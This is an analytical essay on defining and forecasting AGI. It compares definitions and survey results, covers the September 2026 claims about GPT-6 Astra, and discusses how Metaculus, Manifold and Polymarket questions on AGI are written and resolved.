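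## General intelligence as the thing predicted

Forecasts of AGI have the same problem as Cotra's forecast about a mathematics paper, but on a larger scale, because a small change in wording can move the predicted date by decades.

### The main definitions

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*. Surveys of AI researchers by Katja Grace of AI Impacts and colleagues instead use the terms high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour. HLMI is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour is reached when they can do every occupation better and more cheaply.

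*Levels of AGI* (2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposed a grid instead of a single threshold. The grid classifies systems by how well they perform and by whether they are narrow or general. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "superhuman" one outperforms all humans. The paper rated the chatbots of 2023 as "emerging" AGI, one level below competent.

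Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and colleagues took their definition of AGI from psychology. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), they compare AI with a well-educated adult on ten mental abilities, including mathematics, working memory and the storage of long-term memories. François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can make a system skilled at almost any task with enough training data, so a better measure of intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills. ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded, uses this idea in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

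The most detailed definition is the one the Forecasting Research Institute wrote for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the source of the 2050 median mentioned earlier.

| Definition | What AI must be able to do | Compared with | Cost limit | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Humans | None | Not stated |
| HLMI | Every task | Human workers | Cheaper than people | Included |
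| Full automation of labour | Every occupation | Human workers | Cheaper than people | Included |
| Google DeepMind's "competent AGI" | A wide range of tasks | Median skilled adult | None | Excluded |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten mental abilities | Well-educated adult | None | Excluded |
| ARC Prize | Learn any skill a human can | Human efficiency at learning | None | Not stated |
| LEAP | 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional in 2025 | Five times the cost of human labour | Excluded |

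Someone checking OpenAI's definition would have to put a value on all work and then find the share that AI does better. "Most" work could mean most hours, most wages or most kinds of task. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects that economic value depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). If AI makes a kind of work very cheap, that work may stop counting as valuable just as AI becomes good at it.

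OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", which is even harder to measure. Journalists add variations. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reported that OpenAI once defined AGI as a system able to do "all economically valuable work". Changing "most" to "all" makes the definition much harder to meet.

Employment figures can't show whether HLMI or full automation of labour has been achieved, because Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider what would be feasible, not whether it would be adopted. Machines might be able to do every job while most people were still employed. A checker would need to run trials in each occupation, comparing machines with human workers on both quality and cost.

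The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues is closer to a usable test. They assembled questions for ten abilities, weighted each at 10%, and set AGI at 100%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%. Both got zero for storing long-term memories. Since the total is an average, a system that could not remember anything from one day to the next could still score 90%, and readers might take that to mean it was nearly AGI.

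ARC Prize tests learning directly with ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. The benchmark measures efficiency on one kind of new task, whereas the definition covers any skill a human can acquire.

### How wording moves the date

In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. They randomly assigned each person a question about either high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or full automation of labour, fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, and averaged the curves.

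| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2027 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | 2037 | 2116 |

These answers are hard to reconcile. Occupations are made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too. Full automation should therefore come very slightly after HLMI at the latest, but the researchers put it 69 years later. For comparison, the HLMI date had moved only 13 years since the previous year's survey, from 2060 to 2047, and ChatGPT came out in between.

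The questions leading up to each milestone may explain part of the gap. People in the full-automation group first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. This probably made the obstacles more vivid. People in the HLMI group may have pictured an ordinary task and paid less attention to the word "every". The data don't show which date is closer to what AI researchers really expect.

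The gap matters for grading experts. If machines reach both milestones in 2050, one group of researchers will have been off by three years and the other by 66, although the groups differed systematically only in which question they got.

Asking for a year produces earlier forecasts than asking for a probability. Grace gave an example from the 2016 edition of the survey. People asked for the year in which HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing gave a median answer of 40 years away, while those asked how likely HLMI was within 40 years gave a median of 30%. The first answer gets a Brier penalty of 0.25 whether or not HLMI arrives by then, while the second gets 0.09 if it doesn't and 0.49 if it does. The 2047 figure combines answers to both kinds of question, so it also depends on how many people were asked each.

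The LEAP survey of April and May 2026 asked for both a probability and a year. Experts gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100, with a median year of 2050. Assuming the panel does agree, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would do so by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, with a median year of 2047.

People can easily misread 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. The chance that it both happens and happens by 2050 is roughly

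$$0.80\times 0.50=0.40$$

To reach an overall chance of 50%, the conditional chance has to be $0.50/0.80=62.5\%$, which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. That gives a date in the late 2050s. (The calculation is approximate, because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person.)

LEAP's definition is easier to meet than HLMI's in most respects. It leaves out physical work, allows failure on 10% of tasks and lets the AI cost up to five times as much as a person. LEAP's experts also answered more than two years later, after a great deal of progress. Yet they gave a date slightly later than 2047, when one would expect a much earlier one. The two surveys asked different people, and LEAP's question also requires a majority of the panel to agree, so it isn't clear how much the two groups' opinions about AI really differ.

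The Forecasting Research Institute's article also defines AGI in a footnote, as a commercial system that outperforms "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The main definition requires AI to beat only the 90th percentile, but in every occupation, and it sets a cost limit, which the footnote does not. An AI could satisfy either definition without satisfying the other. Anyone who grades the 2050 forecast will have to use the main definition and ignore the footnote.

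### The claims of September 2026

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". A reporter asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI. According to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, referring to an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

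Brockman was more definite about his own view. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said, according to NDTV. It also reported that OpenAI's documentation for Astra made no such declaration. In an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he thought that either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. He said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, but it hadn't happened that way.

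Information Age reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast. A reader can accept both men's views, but then the announcement gives very little information about what Astra can do.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September, without Brockman's caveats. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that he was replying to the head of the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Nvidia supplied the data centre's chips and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February.

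This was also Huang's second such announcement of the year. According to TechSpot (2026), he said in March that AGI had arrived, citing the success of AI agents such as OpenClaw, and on a recent earnings call he called the milestone senseless because AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. "AGI for certain tasks" would be a contradiction under every definition in the table above.

ARC Prize, whose benchmark featured in the launch, published two scores for Astra. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves, and 99.9% with software that also preserves its internal reasoning between moves. On 96% of levels, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person. ARC Prize still said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence was still lacking. That caution seems right under ARC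 Prize's own definition, because even novel games cover only a small part of what people can learn.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, replied to Huang within hours. Marcus said the post contained "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, and accused Huang of trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". As a test, Marcus pointed to ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had agreed on. An AI would have to manage at least eight of them.

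Forrester, a consultancy, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he also helped write the less demanding definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. The charge is weak because Marcus and Brundage agreed on their tasks in 2024, a year before that definition and almost two years before Astra.

Forrester believes AGI has arrived. In August 2025 it published a definition with four stages and predicted that the lowest, "competent" AGI, would arrive between 2026 and 2030. Publishing the forecast in advance was good practice, but Forrester graded the result itself. It says Astra only just meets two of the three criteria and calls the third, collaboration, "the thin leg". The lowest stage requires only that a system work effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, which most people would not call general.

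The AGI Society, an organisation of AGI researchers, responded on 10 September with a table comparing Astra's results with tests of general intelligence proposed over the decades. These include Turing's imitation game, making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and doing the jobs that people are paid to do. For the imitation game, the table relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. Nobody had tested Astra directly on several of the other abilities. The society concluded that no generally accepted test for AGI exists.

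The AGI Society also raises the question of which system a claim is about. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra had then put it into a form that a computer could check. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it can't support a claim that Astra itself is AGI.

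Others date AGI much earlier. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford declared in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived, arguing that language models could do things nobody had trained them to do. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who promoted the term AGI before companies took it up, thinks current systems don't qualify because they need far more data than a person does. The State of AI Report's October prediction of "AGI 2027" implied that AGI hadn't arrived in September. By autumn 2026, informed people had dated AGI's arrival to 2023, March 2026, September 2026 or the future, though they largely agreed about what the existing models could do.

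### Whether uneven abilities rule out a threshold

One response to this confusion is that AGI can't have an arrival date, because AI has overtaken people at different abilities at very different times. Pocket calculators were superhuman at arithmetic half a century ago, while GPT-5 could answer graduate-level questions but scored zero on storing new long-term memories. By the time AI matches people at the last remaining ability, it will be far ahead of them at nearly everything else. On this view, there is no moment when AI reaches "human level", so there is no date to forecast. Brockman's remark to reporters that AGI had come in bits and pieces is consistent with this view.

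Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, expects the unevenness to persist. He told Information Age that he would eat his hat if Astra didn't fail at some trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Astra's benchmark results look uneven too. The AGI Society lists 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. But these percentages are weak evidence of unevenness, because the two tests differ in difficulty and a skilled person might score above or below 57.9% on Terminal-Bench.

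Unevenness doesn't make "all tasks" incoherent. If AI overtakes people at task $i$ in year $T_i$, then it can do every task in the year

$$T_{\text{all}}=\max(T_1,T_2,\ldots,T_n)$$

The date by which AI can do all tasks is definite, however far apart the dates for individual tasks are. Uneven progress spreads out the dates for "half of tasks", "most tasks" and "all tasks", so the choice among them matters much more.

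An invented example shows by how much. Suppose the share of tasks at which AI is at least as good as people follows an S-shaped curve

$$s(t)=\frac{1}{1+9^{-(t-2030)/5}}$$

where $t$ is the year. AI reaches half of all tasks in 2030, 90% in 2035, 99% in 2040 and 99.9% in 2045. Each extra nine takes about five years, and the curve never quite reaches 100%. Two forecasters could agree on this entire curve and still give dates 15 years apart, because one had "most tasks" in mind and the other "practically all". If the curve rose more slowly, the gap would be longer.

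If AGI means an AI that can do "all tasks", no number of successes can prove that it has arrived, although a single failure is enough to rule an AI out. An AI that fails at 1% of tasks still has a 37% chance of passing 100 tasks chosen at random, since $0.99^{100}=0.37$. In practice the tasks would not be random either, because nobody has a complete list to draw from. The DeepMind researchers accepted that such a list was impossible and suggested a "living" benchmark to which people would keep adding tasks, but those additions would change what counts as AGI after a forecast is made.

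LEAP's 90% rule makes checking possible in principle. If an AI passes 29 tasks drawn at random from an occupation, a checker can be about 95% confident that it can do more than 90% of that occupation's tasks, because an AI that could do exactly 90% would have only a 4.7% chance of passing all 29. Checking 400 occupations this way would take 11,600 trials. Each trial needs a comparison with a professional at the 90th percentile as of 2025, so someone would need to have recorded how well such professionals performed that year. Given the work involved, the Forecasting Research Institute's decision to ask its panel instead is understandable.

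The unevenness of AI's abilities therefore doesn't make the forecasts meaningless, but it does make them hard to grade. Howard's clairvoyant could give the date on which AI became able to do every task on a fixed list, but a human judge would have to rely on a sample of tasks or on other people's opinions.

### Vagueness and disagreement

The arguments of September 2026 mixed two problems that need different remedies. The first is vagueness. "Most economically valuable work" is vague in the same way as "tall", with clear cases on both sides and doubtful ones in between. Brockman described such a doubtful range, less than a couple of years wide, when he said that the threshold might lie at the previous model, at Astra or at the next one.

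A forecaster can deal with vagueness by choosing a cut-off, such as 90% of tasks, even if the exact number is arbitrary. Without a cut-off, a grader can still judge many forecasts. If every reasonable cut-off for some concept of AGI is reached between 2026 and 2032, then confident predictions of 2015 and 2060 were both wrong, and only forecasts within that range are in doubt.

Disagreement means that people are using one word for different concepts. Bach cares about how efficiently a system learns, OpenAI's charter is about the economic value of the system's work, and Agüera y Arcas is satisfied if a system can be asked to do an open-ended range of things. A precise cut-off for any one of these would not satisfy people who care about another. Johnson objects to the charter because he thinks economic value should not define intelligence, and his objection would apply equally if OpenAI replaced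 "most" with "at least 73%".

The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested testing such disputes by banning the disputed word and seeing what is left to argue about. Without the word "AGI", Forrester and Marcus would disagree little about Astra's abilities. Forrester concedes that Astra loses what it learns during a session when the session ends, and that it doesn't adapt to a person's preferences over months. A forecaster facing this kind of disagreement has to ask about each concept separately, under a different name, and accept that the answers may be decades apart.

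LEAP's panel vote deals better with a vague cut-off for general intelligence than with disagreement about what the term means. If panellists share a concept and differ only about the cut-off, the vote will change to yes near the middle of the doubtful range, which is sensible. If they hold different concepts despite the written definition, the date of that change will depend on who is on the panel. It could move because members left or changed their minds about the term, even if AI stayed the same.

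## Writing an AGI question that can be settled

Forecasting platforms avoid arguments over what "AGI" means by replacing the term with a checklist. The question's title still refers to general AI, but the resolution criteria list a few specific tasks, such as building a model car, and the platform settles the question once a single system has done all of them. People who disagree about the nature of intelligence can still agree on whether a system has done these tasks.

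### The two Metaculus checklists

The best-known checklists are on Metaculus, which counts more than 1,700 forecasters for each. The easier one, in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), requires one unified system that can do four things a typical university graduate would find easy. Transpolitica's *Measuring AGI* gives the terms as they stood in June 2022.

| Condition | What the AI must do | Status in 2026 |
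|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass a test of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Passed easier versions |
| Pronoun puzzles | Score at least 90% on a robust Winograd Schema Challenge | Almost certainly met |
| School mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Score met, training data unknown |
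| Video game | Learn *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play | No accepted demonstration |

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, wrote in February 2026 that AI had met every condition except the video game. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the pronoun puzzles and GPT-4 with the SAT. But the question requires a single system to meet every condition. A newer model could presumably match all three results, but each claim also has its own problems.

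A Winograd puzzle tests whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy. Mollick overrated GPT-3. In OpenAI's 2020 paper, it scored at best 77.7% on Winogrande, a harder version of the test. The error hardly matters now because current models are much stronger.

GPT-4's SAT score was around the 90th percentile, well above the requirement. The limit on training data is harder to check. Past SAT papers are easy to find online, and AI companies don't publish full lists of their training data, so an outsider can't confirm that any leading model was trained on fewer than ten.

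The Loebner Prize was an annual contest for chatbots. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* describes the 2018 final, in which four judges each questioned one bot and one human at a time, by instant messaging, for 25 minutes. A bot needed to fool half the judges to win silver. Suppose a bot is so good that the judges can only guess. Each judge then has a 50% chance of mistaking it for the human, and the chance that at least two of the four do so is

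$$1-\frac{1}{16}-\frac{4}{16}=\frac{11}{16}\approx 0.69$$

A perfect bot would therefore miss the medal almost a third of the time. A much weaker bot, with a 30% chance of fooling each judge, would win it 35% of the time. The word "reliably" in the Metaculus question matters a good deal, because a single contest is weak evidence of a bot's ability.

Mollick's claim about GPT-4.5 probably refers to a 2025 experiment. A trader also cites the experiment on the page for *Will we get AGI before 2026?* on Manifold, a play-money prediction market. Participants talked for five minutes with GPT-4.5, which was told to act human, and with a real person. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. The result is impressive, but Loebner judges had five times as long and more experience of unmasking bots.

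*Montezuma's Revenge* is a 1984 Atari game in which a player has to do many things right before earning any points, so a program learns little from random attempts. A 2025 blog post, *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, described the game as the only condition keeping the question open. According to the post, the question had been settled "in spirit" since 2020, the year of GPT-3 and Agent57, a DeepMind program that plays Atari games. But GPT-3 couldn't play Atari games and Agent57 couldn't answer questions, and the single-system rule was meant to exclude that kind of combination.

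GPT-6 Astra's success at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 suggests that a current model might be able to meet this condition. However, those games let a player think for as long as it likes between moves, while an Atari game keeps running. The terms also limit how long the AI can play but not what it can read beforehand, and most language models have probably read walkthroughs of the game.

Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has a harder checklist of tasks, each of which at least some humans can do.

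| Condition | What the AI must do | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Pass a two-hour adversarial test with text, images and audio | No accepted demonstration |
| Robotics | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions | No accepted demonstration |
| Knowledge | Average at least 90% on a set of exam-style questions by Hendrycks and colleagues | Met |
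| Programming | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in the APPS benchmark with its first answer | Probably met |

In an adversarial test, the judges ask questions designed to expose the machine. The Turing test and the model car each require only one successful demonstration. In 2024, OpenAI reported that its o1 model averaged about 92% on the knowledge questions. Developers now rarely publish APPS scores because they have moved on to harder programming tests.

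The terms of this question changed while it was open. In 2022 it also required at least 75% on each of the 57 subjects in the knowledge test, according to Transpolitica. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a copy from March 2026, lists the 90% average but no minimum for each subject. There was a reason to drop the minimum, since an AI that knew the right answers might have failed it. Gema and colleagues rechecked the dataset in 2024 and found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. But the change means that people forecasting in 2022 were predicting a harder event than those forecasting in 2026.

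Metaculus had settled neither question when last checked. AI Forecast Ledger still listed weakly general AI as pending on 4 September 2026, the day after Astra's release. In the second half of the year, Metaculus forecasters gave a median date of 3 September 2027 for the weaker question. In November, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* still listed the stronger question as open, with an estimate of 15 April 2030.

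### The arithmetic of checklists

Checklists have the same problem as detailed scenarios. If four independent conditions each have an 80% chance of being met by a certain date, the chance that AI will have met all four is

$$0.8^4\approx 0.41$$

For the whole list to have an 80% chance, each condition would need about 95%.

Real conditions aren't independent, since a better language model helps with several at once. If AI would meet either all four conditions or none, the chance of meeting all four would be 80%. If it would never miss more than one, the chance would be only 20%, because the four 20% risks of a miss would add up to 80%. A forecaster who gives each condition an 80% chance can therefore defend any figure from 20% to 80% for the whole list, depending on how closely the conditions are connected.

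A checklist is complete only when its slowest condition is met, as with a definition that covers "all tasks". Suppose a forecaster expects AI to meet each of four independent conditions around 2030, with a standard deviation of four years. Each condition has a 50% chance of being met by 2030, but the chance that all four are met by then is only about 6%. By 2034 each has an 84% chance, and the chance for all four is about 50% ($0.84^4\approx 0.50$). The median date for the checklist is four years later than the median for any single condition.

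AI has probably already met the knowledge and programming conditions in Metaculus' stronger question, so anyone answering it now is mostly forecasting when a robot will build a model car and when an AI will pass a two-hour Turing test. If robotics takes longest, progress in mathematics or programming won't directly affect the resolution date.

A list can allow for some failures. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage agreed on ten tasks, of which an AI must manage any eight. If an AI has an independent 80% chance of managing each task, it has an 11% chance of managing all ten and a 68% chance of managing at least eight. This makes the outcome much less dependent on one awkward item. If Metaculus had required three conditions out of four and accepted results from different models, this weaker question would have been settled by February 2026, according to Mollick's count. The disadvantage is that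 the two tasks an AI fails may be the two that matter most.

### How these questions go wrong

The organisation that runs the test may disappear. The Loebner Prize's organisers held the contest for the last time in 2019, in a new format without judges. *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) opened on Metaculus two years later, when there was no longer a contest to award the medal. Five people made forecasts, with a median of July 2031. Metaculus settled the question as "ambiguous" on 27 October 2021, about a month after it opened. The weakly general AI question avoided this problem because it asks for a test "of the type" that would win the medal, so somebody else could run one.

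A question that borrows an existing test also takes on that test's weaknesses. In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, Shieber (1993) argued that the first Loebner contest had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome. Metaculus adopted the Loebner silver medal as a standard 27 years later.

Often nobody has a reason to run the test that would settle a question. A proper two-hour Turing test needs expert judges and human volunteers, and an AI company can get more publicity from a new mathematical proof. On Metaculus, 791 people forecast *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* and gave it a 60% chance, but their forecasts didn't make a test more likely to take place. By December 2024 the question had closed but had not been settled.

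Developers also train their models in ways that make them worse at passing for human. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won the Loebner bronze medal in 2018, pointed out that a person asked for the population of Norway would probably say "no idea". An AI that gives the exact figure reveals that it is a machine, so a contestant has to withhold some correct answers. Judges can also ask for something dangerous and see whether the contestant refuses in the way chatbots typically do. A trader on Manifold argued that the first AGIs will come from large companies that try to stop their models from deceiving people, so a test that requires deception would recognise AGI a year or two late.

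An AI can meet the criteria without persuading people that it is intelligent. In 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, had passed the Turing test. *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) replied that the program used the same tricks as ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot: it repeated the judges' statements with small changes, reacted to keywords and gave vague answers when it had no better reply.

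The same argument could follow if an AI completes Metaculus' stronger checklist. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* asks whether its creator will feel comfortable calling the successful system AGI. Only seven people had traded on it, and they gave a 76% chance that the checklist would prove too weak. All the tasks are short, so an AI might do every one and still be unable to manage a month-long project. The checklist could also prove too strict, since an AI that did all the world's office work but couldn't control a robot would leave Metaculus' question open.

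Some forecasters may answer the title instead of the small print. One way to look for this is to compare a checklist with its parts, since the chance of completing the whole list by a date can't be higher than the chance of meeting any one condition. In October 2025, the estimate on Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was May 2029. The estimate for the stronger AGI question, which includes a similar test, was October 2033. Those dates are in the right order, so the forecasters as a group hadn't obviously ignored the rest of the list. (The comparison is rough, because only 175 people answered the Turing test question.)

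There is more reason to suspect that forecasters on the weaker question didn't read its conditions closely. When a user created Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the median forecast on Metaculus was 18 October 2025. One trader bet against it, citing *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a single system. The date passed and the Metaculus question stayed open. The Metaculus forecasters may have read every condition and been too optimistic, but they had little incentive to read closely. The question can stay open until 2200, and nobody gets a final score before it is settled. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* notes that on real-money markets, people who foresee an event but lose on a technicality are common enough that traders have a rude name for them.

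A question can also become harder to settle if its creator leaves. On Manifold, a market's creator normally decides how it turned out. One user created more than twenty markets on whether AGI would arrive before various years up to 2048, and then deleted the account. According to the description, AGI could in theory do any intellectual task a human can, and would learn quickly and from experience. The description included no way to check this, so the site's moderators had to find a definition after people had already placed bets.

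One moderator proposed copying the criteria of a prominent Manifold market based on a high-quality Turing test. Several traders objected, some because they had bet against AGI on the understanding that the creator would not accept a Turing test. The other market's criteria were still a draft. The moderator then suggested a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that could take over a remote job much as a new employee would. The original description required the AI to learn from experience, and a trader replied that a drop-in worker might do the job without learning. Cancelling the markets would have avoided the choice, but one trader complained that this would take back people's profits years later.

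The moderator admitted that they had bet heavily against AGI in the next few years and expected the remote-worker definition to be harder to meet. They were right to disclose this, but it didn't remove the conflict of interest. If the creator had named a substitute judge when the markets opened, the people choosing the definition would not have needed to know who stood to gain from it.

### Who should decide

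Even when a question has fixed criteria, someone has to judge whether they have been met. Metaculus' administrators decide whether a two-hour Turing test is well designed and whether another robotics demonstration is "sufficiently similar" to building the model Ferrari. But fixed criteria leave the judge only a few narrow decisions, and an outsider can see whether they were reasonable.

Kurzweil and Kapor's bet on the Turing test combines detailed rules with human judgement. Three judges each interview the computer and three people, for two hours apiece, without knowing which one is the computer. The two men negotiated the terms before either knew the result, so each had a reason to look for loopholes that would favour the other. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that an AI will pass before 2030 at 85%. The test is clear enough to settle the bet, but traders on Manifold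 disagreed about whether passing it would show general intelligence, and one called the bet's version "useless".

Marcus and Brundage chose tasks closer to what people might want from an AGI. According to the AGI Society, they regarded success as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Four of the tasks come from a list of five that Marcus had published by 2022, which Transpolitica reproduces: following a film, understanding a novel, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code and turning mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. The newer tasks include writing a Pulitzer-calibre book and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. Deciding whether a book is good enough for a Pulitzer is harder than counting to eight, so the bettors have moved much of the vagueness from the word "AGI" to the separate tasks.

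Even a public declaration, which looks like the easiest thing to check, can be open to dispute. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027* gives the rules of a market on Polymarket, where people bet real money. The market pays out if OpenAI "or an official representative of the company" announces by the end of 2026 that it has created AGI. In September, Greg Brockman, the company's president, said he personally thought AGI was here. He is surely an official representative, but he was giving only his own opinion, so the rules leave it unclear whether his remark counts.

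ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* graded the market's rules C for clarity in June, when the price implied a 12% chance. The rules rely on official information from OpenAI and "a consensus of credible reporting", without specifying which counts if they conflict. Disputes go to UMA, a system where holders of a digital token vote on the outcome.

Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* describes a market that relies on OpenAI alone to verify the announcement, which makes the question easier to settle. In April 2026, the market's prices implied a 15% chance of an announcement before 2027 and a 44% chance before 2030. However, these are forecasts of what OpenAI will say about itself. It could announce AGI early to attract investors, or avoid the term for legal reasons, without any change in what its AI can do.

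OpenAI and Microsoft had an unusually strong reason to find a workable definition of AGI, because their contract depended on one. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that the original agreement would have ended their exclusive deal if OpenAI achieved AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any AGI declaration by OpenAI, according to Willison's (2026) history of the clause. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

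The panel sensibly addressed the conflict of interest, and the 2030 limit meant that those rights could not depend on an unresolved argument forever. But the arrangement lasted only about six months. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement that it said would provide "long-term clarity". Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI's revenue payments, which run through 2030 up to a cap, no longer depend on technological progress. Both companies had large sums at stake and good lawyers, and they chose calendar dates over a definition of AGI. They may have had other commercial reasons, but their choice is not an encouraging precedent for anyone who wants a contract or a law to take effect when AGI arrives.

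Expert panels work better if the question names the experts beforehand. The Manifold market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 required agreement by "industry experts", and one trader refused to bet on those terms because they considered such experts biased. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids part of this problem by using a panel it has already recruited and a written definition. A panel can consider evidence that the question's writer did not anticipate. But it can also be wrong, so forecasters have to predict the panel's opinion as well as the technology.

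A resolution council is a standing panel that settles many questions for different forecasting projects. A group called Parallel Forecast set one up with AI researchers who volunteered to judge difficult cases. One of its purposes was to settle questions about things AI could do but nobody had tried. Suppose someone predicted in 2000 that a program would be able to teach itself to play Othello at a superhuman level by 2020. The methods that succeeded at chess and Go would very probably have worked, but on a literal reading the prediction could still fail if nobody tried them on Othello. The council could instead decide whether it was more than 95% confident that an experiment with the technology of 2020 would have succeeded.

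A council could ask the same about *Montezuma's Revenge* or the model Ferrari, so that a missing test wouldn't delay a verdict. The verdict would then rest on informed opinion instead of a demonstration. AI researchers have often been surprised by what their systems could and couldn't do, so the council should ask for an actual trial whenever one is practical. It also needs a way to replace its members, because the question can stay open until 2200.

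### Precision and relevance

The more precisely a question describes an event, the less the event tends to resemble what people mean by AGI. In an extreme case, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define AGI as AI that could generate about $100 billion in profits, according to a 2024 report in *The Information*. An accountant could check actual profits, but a company might earn that much from a narrow product, or build a very general AI and lose money on it. Even under this definition, people could dispute whether an AI qualified, because the definition concerned what the AI *could* earn.

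Precise criteria also become outdated. In 2020 a score of 90% on pronoun puzzles seemed to require common sense. Developers then built models that reached this score while lacking many other abilities, so it was no longer much evidence of generality. A public checklist also encourages developers to train for the tasks on it. Someone could meet the robotics condition, which is meant to test general ability, with a robot designed mainly to assemble model cars.

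How much this matters depends on the purpose of the question. A clear but unimportant event is better for measuring calibration than an important one that nobody can settle. A forecast about *Montezuma's Revenge* gives a usable score even if the game has nothing to do with general intelligence. The same forecast is nearly useless to a government that wants to know when most office work could be automated. A panel's answer to a well-written question about office work would be useful to that government, even though it would be partly a matter of opinion.

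Metaculus could have learned more from its checklists by also asking about each condition separately. It would then have settled the weaker question's condition on pronoun puzzles years ago and scored forecasters on it, while the argument about Turing tests continued. Separate questions would also show which condition people expect to be met last. Metaculus could also ask whether a named panel will describe the first system that meets every condition as AGI. Manifold's small market on the stronger checklist already does something similar, but it relies on a single judge, who may no longer have an account when the market needs to be settled.

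## Scoring a forecast of a date that has not arrived

Nobody can give a forecast of AGI's arrival a final score until AGI arrives, however well the question is worded. But the part of the forecast that covers years already past can be tested now. For example, if someone said in 2020 that AGI had a 30% chance of arriving by 2025, that probability can be scored, while what they said about the 2040s can't be tested yet.

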